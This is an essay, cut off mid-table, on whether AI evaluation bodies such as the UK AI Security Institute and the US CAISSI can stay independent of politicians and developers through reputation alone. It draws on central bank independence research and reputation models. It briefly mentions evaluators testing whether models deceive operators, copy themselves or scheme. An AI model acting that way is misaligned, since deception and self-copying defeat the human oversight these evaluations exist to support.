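# Can AI evaluation bodies become independent through reputation alone?

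## What would it mean for an AI evaluation body to be independent?

An AI evaluation body is an organisation, outside the companies that develop AI models, that tests those models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports what it finds. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable at the time. The British government founded the first state-backed one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar organisations, including France and Japan. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn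 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Several private organisations do the same kind of work.

The people who receive AI evaluation results often have a stake in them. Ministers and presidents want both safe models and a thriving AI industry, and developers want to sell their models. A result is of little use to anyone else unless they can believe that nobody with a stake in it has shaped it, a condition usually called independence.

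### From access to verdict

Many leading models run only on their developers' own computers, so an outside evaluator can test one before its release only if the developer grants access. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself for anyone to download, so CAISSI needed no permission to assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

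The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, names four areas for testing. Testers ask whether a model could help someone commit a cyberattack or make a weapon, what harm it might do to society, how easily an attacker can break its safeguards, and whether it has abilities that could put it beyond human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. A tester might place the model in a sealed computer environment, set it to break into a mock network and record how far it gets. Testers combine the results of many such trials into a measurement. In May 2026, AISI published its finding that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A minister later reported this to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). At that rate, if models can manage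 a one-hour task today, they will manage an eight-hour task in fifteen months.

The last step is the report, which may go to the developer, officials, the public or only one of these. An evaluation body's verdict is its stated finding about a model, whether or not it also makes a recommendation on release. Most verdicts cannot block a release, so a developer can receive a worrying one and release the model anyway. The UK government wrote at the outset that AISI would not label any system "safe", that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. This is partly because a test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability does not prove that the ability is absent, since a cleverer prompt or better tools might have drawn it out.

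### Who pays, who grants access, who can dismiss the head

Government institutes depend on public money. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. CAISSI gets $10 million, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. AISI's access has always depended on pledges by the leading companies, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also describes voluntary agreements. Politicians control who leads both institutes. One CAISSI director was fired in April 2026, within days of being hired, and another, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the UK, the Cabinet Office, the Prime Minister and the AI minister jointly announced AISI's new vice-chair in September 2026. AISI has no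 statute of its own, so its directors are protected only by the civil service's ordinary employment rules.

Non-profit evaluators are funded mainly by donations. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept some money from AISI and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU's AI regulator. METR still relies on developers for access to their models, and they give it large amounts of free model use. A non-profit's board, rather than a minister, appoints and dismisses its head. But non-profits can still take money from AI companies, and Epoch AI, another research non-profit, has contracts with several large ones, including Google (Epoch AI, *Support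 Us*).

Investors and customers fund commercial testers such as the British firm Faculty. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models scheme (covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend), began under a non-profit sponsor. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Apollo Research (2026) raised its first round from venture investors, keeps some philanthropic funding for research and governance, and builds monitoring products, initially for companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. A developer can therefore be both a customer and the subject of a test. Apollo also relies on developers for access to their models, and its board can dismiss its chief. It has reserved the board's third and sixth seats for "mission directors", who are independent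 of the firm and its funders and may put the mission first. They have one vote on a board of three and would have two on a board of six, a minority in both cases.

### Legal and actual independence

An evaluation body has legal (*de jure*) independence when the law protects it, for example by giving its head a fixed term, guaranteeing its own budget and requiring it to publish. Its actual (*de facto*) independence is how far it reaches and publishes its findings without interference. A body can have either kind without the other. A ministry may dictate the wording of every report even though a statute guarantees the director five years in office, and an office with no statute may publish embarrassing results for decades because nobody dares to stop it.

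AISI and CAISI have almost no legal independence. Britain's technology secretary changed AISI's name in a speech at the Munich Security Conference and wrote to the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee ten days later (Kyle, 2025). The US Commerce Secretary also remade the American institute by announcement (NIST, 2025). The British government had earlier promised to put AISI on a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). But in November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

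A body can also be independent of one party but not another. AISI's founding paper promised evaluations free of commercial pressure, and public funding partly achieves this, but it also leaves the institute a directorate of a ministry. No minister can reorganise METR, but a developer that dislikes its work can refuse it access next time. A government institute may also depend on another country's government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a report that the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews, so the institute lost 17 days of access.

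An evaluation body can lose influence by keeping its distance from government. ABC News quotes critics who fear that closer ties to the White House could mute CAISSI's findings, but it also notes the opposing argument that proximity could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. AISI is a fair example of the access that closeness can bring. Its two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the next day he read their letter aloud to a committee of MPs (transcribed in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run day to day, might have waited longer for that attention. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute would accept that disadvantage and make AISI such a body.

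### The finding and the decision

Test results are separate from the decision to release a model, delay it, or restrict who may use it. Testers are the right people to ask whether a model can guide a novice through making a toxin, because that is a matter of evidence. But whether a country should bear that risk for the sake of faster drug research depends on how its people weigh the two, and testers have no special authority to answer for them. The Commons committee likewise wrote that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The Tony Blair Institute also sees a practical reason to keep AISI out of these decisions, because regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

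In practice the developer usually makes the decision, rather than testers or elected officials. The committee lists the lack of any power to halt a deployment among ten gaps in Britain's framework, and voluntary cooperation does not oblige a developer to act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. Governments can still step in abruptly. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a speaker said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make two of its models, Mythos and Fable, unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen.

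Findings and decisions are also harder to separate than they sound. Testers must judge which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and what level of performance to call alarming. AISI's November letter shows how close a finding can come to a decision. Its directors wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that they remained highly uncertain. This was a forecast, but readers would take it as a warning. Burnham responded with his own four principles for AI, the first of which was human control, and the public could read both the forecast and the principles.

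If officials may properly decide whether an AI system is released, an evaluation body's independence depends on whether its findings are published unaltered. A minister who publishes a grave verdict and still allows the release has not compromised that independence, but one who deletes the word "grave" has.

A public report can be "intact" without including every detail. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, and testers see companies' trade secrets only after promising to keep them confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for such material. A sensible test is whether readers of the public version would reach the same conclusion about the model's danger as readers of the full report. The public version could then omit instructions for making a pathogen, but not the report's conclusion.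 The UK government's founding paper says that AISI will share results "as appropriate" but leaves open who judges what is appropriate.

### How politicians can override a verdict

An override is a political decision that disregards, changes or suppresses a verdict. A law could guard against each of these.

| Form of override | What it could look like | Legal protection against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the verdict | A minister buys a model for the health service and never mentions the institute's published warning about it. | A duty to answer each verdict in public |
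| Editing it | An adviser changes "can assist an attack" to "may offer limited assistance" before the report goes out. | The body's sole authority over its own text |
| Stopping publication | A department files a finished report as an internal paper and releases nothing. | A duty to publish |
| Replacing the head | A president dismisses a director a week after an unwelcome finding. | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated cause |
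| Moving staff | A ministry transfers the three people who test for biological risks to another office. | The body's own control of hiring and postings |
| Cutting funds | A treasury halves the budget in the year after a critical report. | A budget set for several years |
| Cutting access | A government asks developers to stop sending models to the testers. | A legal right to test models before release |

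Ignoring a finding differs from the other kinds of override because it leaves the finding itself unchanged. A minister who openly considers a finding and rejects it is engaging in ordinary politics. This becomes an override only when the minister acts as though the finding did not exist.

The other forms of interference vary in how easily an outsider can notice them. A dismissal is public, though the reason for it may not be. A staff transfer looks like routine administration, and readers of an edited report can't see that it was edited. Replacing the head and cutting funds also influence future verdicts. A new director who knows why the last one left may soften the next report without any instruction, which leaves no act of interference for anyone to discover.

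Developers can also undermine an evaluator by withholding a model or blacking out parts of what the evaluator publishes, as the MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently done. These actions can damage a finding as badly as an override, but they don't count as overrides because no politician takes them.

Most evaluation bodies have none of the protections in the table's last column, but they can build a reputation. A body's reputation is what an audience believes about its competence and honesty, based on its past conduct. Its credibility is the degree to which an audience expects it to do what it says, or believes what it reports. The firmest support for both would be a track record, a public list of past verdicts that anyone can check against what later happened. A politician who buried a warning from a body with a strong record might face resignations, hostile questions in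 the legislature, or blame if the model went on to do the harm the body had predicted. These consequences would follow only if someone noticed and cared enough to act. Can a record of good verdicts, with no legal protection behind it, deter politicians from such overrides?

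## What does central bank research show about legal and actual independence?

Economists have studied this problem longest in central banks, the public institutions that set interest rates or control the money supply. Politicians have a constant reason to interfere with them, because cheap credit brings jobs and votes within months, while the inflation it causes comes later, often under a different government. Many governments have therefore passed laws to keep themselves out of monetary policy, and researchers have spent more than thirty years studying whether those laws work.

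Central banks are better suited than any other kind of agency to checking whether legal independence matches actual independence. Nearly every country has one, its charter is public, and the press reports when a governor leaves. Statistical offices also publish inflation rates every month, which provides an agreed measure of whether the bank did its job. AI evaluation bodies have no comparable measure. They also have less power, because they can only report their findings, while a central bank can refuse to cut rates. If legal and actual independence differ even in central banks, they can probably differ more easily in AI testing.

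### Scoring statutes and counting governors

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared central banks in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It measured legal independence by scoring 16 features of each bank's charter from 0 (least independent) to 1 and combining the scores into one index.

| Part of the charter | Weight | What earns a high score |
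|---|---|---|
| The governor | 0.20 | A term of more than eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal, no other government post |
| Policy-making | 0.15 | The bank alone sets monetary policy and has the last word in conflicts over its objectives |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Price stability is the main or only goal |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | No loans, or small and short ones at market interest rates |

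A four-year term for the governor scores only 0.25, and a charter that lets ministers dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0 on dismissal. Rules on lending to the government carry half of the total weight. A government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money, even if the charter protects the governor. The researchers chose the weights using their own judgement, but equal weights gave very similar results.

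To measure actual independence, Cukierman and colleagues counted how often the governor changed. A turnover rate of 0.2 changes a year means governors last five years on average. A government that often picks a new governor has many chances to pick an obedient one, and a governor who expects to leave before the government does has little reason to plan past the next election. Since most electoral cycles last at least four years, the researchers guessed that independence drops seriously somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year. No rich country averaged more than 0.2 over the four decades, but more than half of the developing countries did. Argentina had the highest rate, 0.93, or a new governor about every 13 months. The legal term there was four years, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed.

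Low turnover among governors is weaker evidence of independence than high turnover is of dependence, because a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. The researchers suspected this of Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, so they also sent monetary specialists a questionnaire about practice, such as who won when the bank and the government disagreed and who set the bank's budget. They got usable answers for 23 countries.

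None of these measures correlated closely with any other. The length of a governor's legal term explained very little of how long governors actually stayed. Six countries show how far apart the measures could be in the 1980s:

| Country | Legal index | Governor changes a year | Average inflation (%, log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5 |
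| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 41 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 143 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |

The log scale compresses high rates. Argentina's 143 means that prices roughly quadrupled every year.

### Which measure goes with low inflation

Cukierman and colleagues tested whether legal and actual independence were each related to inflation by including measures of both in one regression. They treated each country in each decade as one observation and measured inflation as the share of money's value lost in a year, so 100% inflation counts as a loss of one half.

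In rich countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, and the legal index had a statistically significant coefficient of −0.06. Moving from Japan's score to West Germany's would go with a yearly loss in money's value about three percentage points smaller, roughly the difference between 9% and 5% inflation. In developing countries, the legal index had no detectable link to inflation, but governor turnover had a strong one, with a coefficient of 0.28. If governors there lasted two years on average instead of five, the yearly loss would be about eight points greater, which is the difference between 11% and 23% inflation. Cukierman and colleagues thought that officials in rich countries might follow the law more faithfully. They found no sign that charters mattered even in developing countries that kept their governors for a long time.

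Limits on lending to the government produced nearly all of the result for rich countries. The rules on appointing governors, making policy and stating objectives added nothing significant. For an AI evaluation body, the closest thing to a lending limit would be a plain rule about what ministers may not make it do, such as withhold a finished report. The data may understate the value of a fixed term, however, because governments in rich countries rarely pushed governors out.

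Cukierman and colleagues expected that any law could be circumvented. Their article opens with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies in a box, ties it with string and sets it on a high shelf to stop himself and Toad from eating them. After each step, Toad points out that they can still get to the cookies.

They also thought that reputation could partly substitute for legal independence. A governor who keeps prices stable and outlasts several heads of government may become too well regarded to challenge, because the government does not want to upset the financial markets. But a government can also exploit reputation by appointing a respected governor and pursuing inflationary policy until the public's trust runs out. Their example was Arthur Burns, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1970s.

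### Do bad results cost governors their jobs?

Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover of central bank governors in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted higher turnover. They called this a vicious circle, in which inflation discredits the bank and makes it harder for the bank to resist the treasury.

Cukierman and Webb (1995), in *Political Influence on the Central Bank*, tried to isolate politically caused departures by counting only the governors who lost their posts within six months of a change of government. This happened more often in developing countries, and countries where it happened often tended to have higher inflation. The measure captures political influence better than a simple count of departures, but it misses governors who give in to a new government and stay.

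Other researchers questioned how widely the original finding applies. In *Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?*, de Haan and Kooi (2000) collected figures on the turnover of central bank governors in 82 developing countries in the 1980s. They found a link between turnover and inflation only when they included the countries with very high inflation. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) followed governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. They found that high inflation, elections and political instability all raised a governor's chance of being replaced.

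A director's departure is therefore a reason to examine what led to it. The US AI testing centre lost two directors in 2026, a far higher rate than the one that worried Cukierman and colleagues, but two departures are too few for a reliable average, and the rate alone doesn't show why the directors left.

Ana Carolina Garriga extended the 1992 scoring method to central bank statutes in 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* uses a more detailed index of 42 criteria, covering 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. Legal independence generally increased over those decades.

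In studies of more countries, the effect of legal independence on inflation seems to depend on other conditions. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti (2001), in *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies*, scored the new central bank laws of 26 formerly socialist countries for independence. The scores had no relation to inflation early in the move to a market economy, but higher scores went with lower inflation once market reforms had gone far enough. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favoured significant results. A link between independence and lower inflation remained after they corrected for this.

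In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues used governors' biographies, press coverage and expert opinions and found that appointments had become more political since the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to shield the bank. They also found that political appointments were associated with lower actual independence. In Ukraine in 2010, for example, governor Volodymyr Stelmakh came under pressure to resign in favour of Serhiy Arbuzov, who had a political background, while the bank's formal independence rose. A law that protects governors from dismissal gives a government more reason to choose them carefully at the start. Similarly, a secure ten-year term would protect the director of an AI evaluator from political pressure, but it would also keep an ally of the industry in place if the minister had picked one.

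### Japan, Argentina and Turkey

Until a new law took effect in 1998, the Bank of Japan worked under a wartime statute that gave the government wide powers over it. Its legal independence score of 0.18 was among the lowest in the rich world, yet Japan's inflation in the 1980s was as low as West Germany's. Cukierman and colleagues attributed this to the Ministry of Finance, which strongly influenced the bank and was unusually averse to inflation. We can therefore learn little from Japan about whether a bank can resist a government without legal protection, because the Bank of Japan seldom had to. An AI institute could be in the same position for years. A minister who cares about safety would publish its worst findings, and outsiders could mistake this for the institute's independence until someone else became minister.

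Argentina shows the opposite mismatch. In January 2010 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner wanted to use about $6.6 billion of the central bank's reserves to pay the state's debts. The governor, Martín Redrado, refused to transfer them, and she dismissed him by decree. The bank's charter required her to consult a committee of Congress first, and a judge reinstated him the next day. He was out by the end of the month, and in March the government took reserves to pay its creditors. The statute delayed his departure by about three weeks, which gave the public time to learn what the dispute was about but did not change the outcome.

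Turkey gave its central bank a modern independence law in 2001. After the country moved to a presidential system in 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan could appoint governors by decree. He believed, against mainstream economics, that high interest rates cause inflation, and he dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The last, Naci Ağbal, was dismissed after about four months in the post, two days after he raised rates sharply. By autumn 2022 inflation was above 80%. Each new governor also learned from the previous dismissal that raising rates could get them dismissed, which probably gave Erdoğan more lasting control than the dismissals themselves.

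### Does the law work, or the people who want low inflation?

These cases suggest that legal independence depends on someone wanting what the law protects. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, used this idea to object to the whole line of research, arguing that governments did not adopt independent central banks at random. Banks and other financial firms tend to dislike inflation, and where they had the most political influence, they obtained both an independent central bank and low inflation. On this view, the law is partly a result of the same influence that produced low inflation.

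He tested the idea with an index of how effectively a country's financial sector could oppose inflation. A country gained a point if its banks could also deal in securities or insurance, since firms with similar businesses find it easier to agree on a political goal. It gained as much as one more point if the central bank did not supervise the banks, which gave them fewer reasons to quarrel with the central bank. It gained another point if it was a federal state, where he expected lobbies with a national reach to do better. He then subtracted a measure of how many parties divided the legislature.

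Across 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, Posen's index predicted the central bank's legal independence. When he included both his index and the legal independence index in the same regression for inflation, his was still associated with lower inflation, but the legal index no longer was. An increase of one standard deviation in his index was associated with inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. The pattern was weaker but still held when he added 15 developing countries with low or moderate inflation.

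Posen thought that price stability needed both statutory powers and political support. He expected that an independence law no one defended would fail when fighting inflation became painful. A reputation ought likewise to protect a body only if someone with influence will defend it. AI evaluators have no obvious counterpart to the bankers who defend central banks, and the companies with the easiest access to ministers are the developers whose models the evaluators test.

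In *Inflation Culture, Central Bank Independence and Price Stability* (1998), Hayo gave the general public the role that Posen had given the financial sector. He used European opinion surveys to estimate how strongly people's wish for low inflation responded to changes in actual inflation. He argued that some societies develop a shared aversion to inflation, which leads them to create an independent central bank, and that the bank's good results then strengthen the aversion.

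Critics disputed both versions. De Haan and Van 't Hag (1995) found only mixed support for Posen's hypotheses. Van Lelyveld suggested that the causation might run the other way, with high inflation leading banks to lobby for a more obedient central bank. Survey evidence also makes it harder to explain national differences by public attitudes. According to the Bank of England's *Public attitudes about inflation*, between 75% and 95% of people typically call price stability "very important", which leaves little variation between countries. European surveys from 2002 to 2010 did not show the expected gap between a strict north and a lax south. Once researchers adjusted for actual inflation, northerners were less worried than southerners.

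A good record does not reliably win public support either. Hayat and Farvaque (2012), in *Public attitudes towards central bank independence*, examined surveys on the planned European Central Bank in 15 countries between 1998 and 2000. A country's inflation record did not fully explain who wanted the new bank to be independent. Education, income, employment and how well informed people were had more effect. An AI evaluator with a record of correct verdicts should not assume that the public knows about it, or that those who do will see it as a reason to keep the evaluator independent of ministers.

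The objection is still serious, because a sample of 17 rich countries cannot cleanly separate the effect of a law from the effect of the politics that produced it. The statutes therefore deserve less credit, but not necessarily none, since people can defend an institution more effectively when they have a law to point to.

### Measuring the pressure itself

Legal independence scores and governor departures both miss cases where a governor gives in to political pressure and stays in office. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) tries to observe pressure more directly by recording each mention of it in analysts' country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards. About a tenth of the banks faced pressure in an average year, nearly always for easier credit. The true figure is probably higher, since outside analysts can only report what they hear about. Banks with strong legal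 protection also faced pressure, and inflation tended to be higher afterwards.

In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Drechsel used US presidents' diaries to count their personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. The number varied widely between presidents. Richard Nixon had 160 contacts, for example, and Bill Clinton had 6. Contacts can be innocent, so Drechsel identified the effects of pressure using the well-documented episode in which Nixon pressed Fed chairman Arthur Burns for easy money before the 1972 election. He estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would raise US prices by about 8% in the long run with no clear gain in output. Nixon's pressure worked without anyone dismissing Burns or amending the Federal Reserve Act. The estimate, however, relies heavily on one president and one chairman.

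AI evaluation bodies could produce similar evidence with little effort. If AISI or CAISI published a log of every meeting in which a minister, an adviser or a developer discussed an unfinished report, outsiders could check whether meetings clustered before changes to the report's wording. Like the presidential diaries, the log would miss informal conversations.

### The Federal Reserve before the Supreme Court

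A recent dispute in the United States has tested how well legal protection works when a president openly challenges it. The Federal Reserve Act gives each governor a 14-year term and allows the president to remove one only "for cause". In August 2025 Donald Trump told the governor Lisa Cook that he was removing her, citing allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board, which she denies. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), she argues that the president wants to force the bank to reduce borrowing costs.

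A similar dispute was already under way at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute also protected its commissioners from removal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), she learned only that her continued service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities.

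The Supreme Court decided both cases on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

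In *Trump v. Cook* the Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the Court's reasoning that courts may review a president's claim to have cause, and that a governor must receive notice and a chance to answer before removal takes effect. Cook had received neither. The majority also upheld the governors' protection against removal without cause, because it saw the Federal Reserve as the successor of the national banks that the founding generation had kept apart from politics. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times, so the exception depends on their two votes.

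The government had not challenged the constitutionality of Cook's protection, but the majority addressed it anyway, so as not to "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions. The justices probably would not have done this for an obscure agency. The Federal Reserve's reputation seems to have helped it keep its legal protection, an effect that the statistical studies cannot detect.

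The protection may still turn out to be mostly procedural. The Court said "cause" must be substantial but did not define it further, and noted that the president could try again with proper notice and a hearing. He did so in October 2026 by setting up a committee of inquiry (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its three members are his top economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the head of another agency whom he appointed. Cook's lawyer called it a façade and said she would not attend. The hearing is now due on 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). So far the statute has kept Cook in office for more than fifteen months after the president first tried to remove her, while Slaughter's did not prevent her removal.

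These rulings narrow what Congress could offer an AI evaluation body. CAISSI has no historical link to the early national banks, so a law giving its director a fixed term with dismissal only for cause might not survive in court. The outcome would depend largely on the body's powers. The Court treated making binding rules, deciding cases and suing as executive power, and testing a model and publishing the result involves none of these. A legal right to demand access to a company's model looks more like executive power, so granting it would make the testers less dependent on developers but might let the president dismiss their director at will. The Court also left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, who might include the head of a centre inside the Commerce Department.

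The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general rules for how agencies do their work. So Congress could probably still require CAISSI to publish each verdict by a set date and record any change requested by officials outside the testing team. If a president replaced the director, the new one would have to meet the same requirements.

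## How can reputation stand in for a legal commitment, and when does it fail?

Such a publication rule would bind a new director regardless of what the director wanted. Without one, an evaluation body will report honestly only as long as it expects to lose more by slanting a finding than it would gain. In the 1980s, economists worked out when the same condition holds for central banks. A bank could promise low inflation, but once people believed the promise, the bank could gain by breaking it.

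### The temptation to break a promise

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, imagined a policymaker who sets inflation in every period and wants to keep this loss small:

loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is actual inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed contracts and bought bonds, and a and b are positive numbers. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the gain from unexpected inflation. It can reduce unemployment, and it shrinks the real value of the government's debts. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each extra point of unexpected inflation cut the real value of its debt by about $10 billion.

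A policymaker who takes expectations as given keeps raising inflation until the marginal harm, aπ, equals the marginal gain, b, which happens at π = b/a. But the public can do the same calculation and expects inflation of b/a, so the gain from surprise inflation disappears. The country ends up with inflation of b/a and a loss of b²/(2a). If a law held inflation at zero and everyone believed it would, the loss would be zero.

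Without the law, the policymaker is bound only by a promise. If people expect zero inflation and the policymaker sets it at b/a instead, the harm is b²/2a and the gain from surprise is b²/a, so the loss falls from zero to −b²/2a. Barro and Gordon called this difference, b²/2a, the temptation.

The public's response to a broken promise restrains the policymaker. Barro and Gordon assumed that people trust a policymaker who did what they expected in the previous period. After a broken promise, they expect inflation of b/a for one period, the policymaker can do no better than deliver it, and then trust returns. The punishment is therefore one period's loss of b²/2a, multiplied by q, the weight the policymaker puts on the next period, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means caring about it as much as this one. Since q is below 1, the punishment is always smaller than the temptation, and reputation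 alone cannot sustain zero inflation.

It can sustain a less ambitious promise. If the policymaker promises inflation of π*, the temptation shrinks to (a/2)(b/a − π*)² and the expected punishment to q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π*²]. The best promise that people can believe is the one at which the two are equal. Dividing both sides by (a/2)(b/a − π*) leaves b/a − π* = q(b/a + π*), which gives

π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

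If b/a is 10%, the results are as follows.

| Weight on the next period (q) | Lowest inflation that reputation can sustain | Share of the excess inflation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 33% |
| 0 | 10% | None |

A patient policymaker with a reputation to lose does almost as well as one bound by law. If trust never returned after a broken promise of zero inflation, the policymaker would lose q/(1 − q) times b²/2a, where q is the weight placed on the next period relative to the current one and b²/2a is the one-time gain from breaking the promise. Even zero inflation would then be sustainable for any q of at least 0.5. Barro and Gordon showed that the punishment must last for some time, because a policymaker who could restore a lost reputation at once would lose nothing by breaking a promise. They had no satisfactory way to say how long a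 real public would stay suspicious.

For an evaluation body, the counterpart of inflation is softening, which means describing findings as less serious than they are. Suppose testers find that a model can plan a cyberattack, and the body reports that the model offers "limited assistance". This pleases the developer that grants access and perhaps the minister who sets the budget, but it helps them only while readers take the body's words at face value. Once readers expect softening, they read "limited" as "serious", and the body has made its reports vaguer for no gain. A body that cares enough about its future credibility will mostly resist, though its reports will still be a little softer than the evidence warrants.

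### Short horizons and large stakes

The weight q depends on the policymaker's chance of staying in office as well as on patience. Barro and Gordon noted that q is lower if the policymaker's time in office might end in any period. An official who would otherwise weigh next year at 0.9, but who has an even chance of losing the post before then, has a q of 0.45, which raises the lowest sustainable inflation in the example from 0.5% to 3.8%. A known final date is worse, because the policymaker has no reason to protect a reputation in the last period and so cheats. People foresee this, so good conduct in the period before brings no benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Grossman (1987), in *A Generic Model of Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Reputation*, likewise found that whether reputation can approximate a binding commitment depends critically on the policymaker's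 prospects of survival and the public's memory.

A director who expects to leave within months has little reason to protect a reputation that will mostly benefit a successor. That is a bad sign for the US testing centre, which lost two directors in 2026. Career staff who expect to stay for ten years have more reason to protect it, so a body whose scientists sign its reports may guard its reputation more consistently than one whose director approves the wording.

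The expectation of dismissal can also undermine good conduct. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models officeholders whom a succession of voters can replace. Some officeholders always work hard, and the rest do so only when it benefits them. Even when hard work is a small burden, officeholders are patient and results are easy to interpret, the model has a bad outcome as well as a good one. In the bad outcome, voters remove people with good records because they correctly expect them to slack off. The economists warn that replacing politicians and career officials can become a self-fulfilling norm that destroys the incentive to build a reputation.

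Barro and Gordon's public also learns the inflation rate every period, whereas readers of safety reports may never learn that a sentence was softened. If softening comes to light only one time in five, the expected punishment is a fifth as large, and a q of 0.9 has the same effect as a q of 0.18. Sustainable inflation in the example then rises to 6.9%, most of the way back to its level without reputation.

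Reputation can also fail when the stakes are unusually high. Barro and Gordon considered a policymaker who knows when surprise inflation would be especially valuable, as in a war or a recession. If b, the benefit of surprise inflation, doubles for one period, the temptation to abandon a promise of zero inflation quadruples, while the punishment, which depends on ordinary periods to come, stays the same. They concluded that a policymaker would accept painfully low inflation in normal times to build credibility and then use it up in emergencies. In their model the public shares the gains from surprise inflation, but readers of a safety report gain nothing when an evaluation body uses up its credibility this way. The body could report faithfully on twenty minor models and then soften its verdict on the one that a government most wants released.

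### Learning whether a body is firm or weak

The public in this model knows exactly what the policymaker wants. In practice people have to guess, especially with a new institution. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) analyzes this uncertainty with a theory of reputation that the game theorists David Kreps and Robert Wilson developed. In the paper's model, the public does not know whether it faces a firm institution, which always keeps inflation down, or a weak one, which would like to surprise people with higher inflation but may imitate a firm one for a while.

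People judge an institution's good behavior by how many weak institutions would have behaved as well. Suppose that 20 of 100 new institutions are firm and 80 are weak, and that a weak one holds firm half the time when tested.

| Tests passed | Firm institutions with a clean record | Weak institutions with a clean record | Chance that one with a clean record is firm |
|---|---|---|---|
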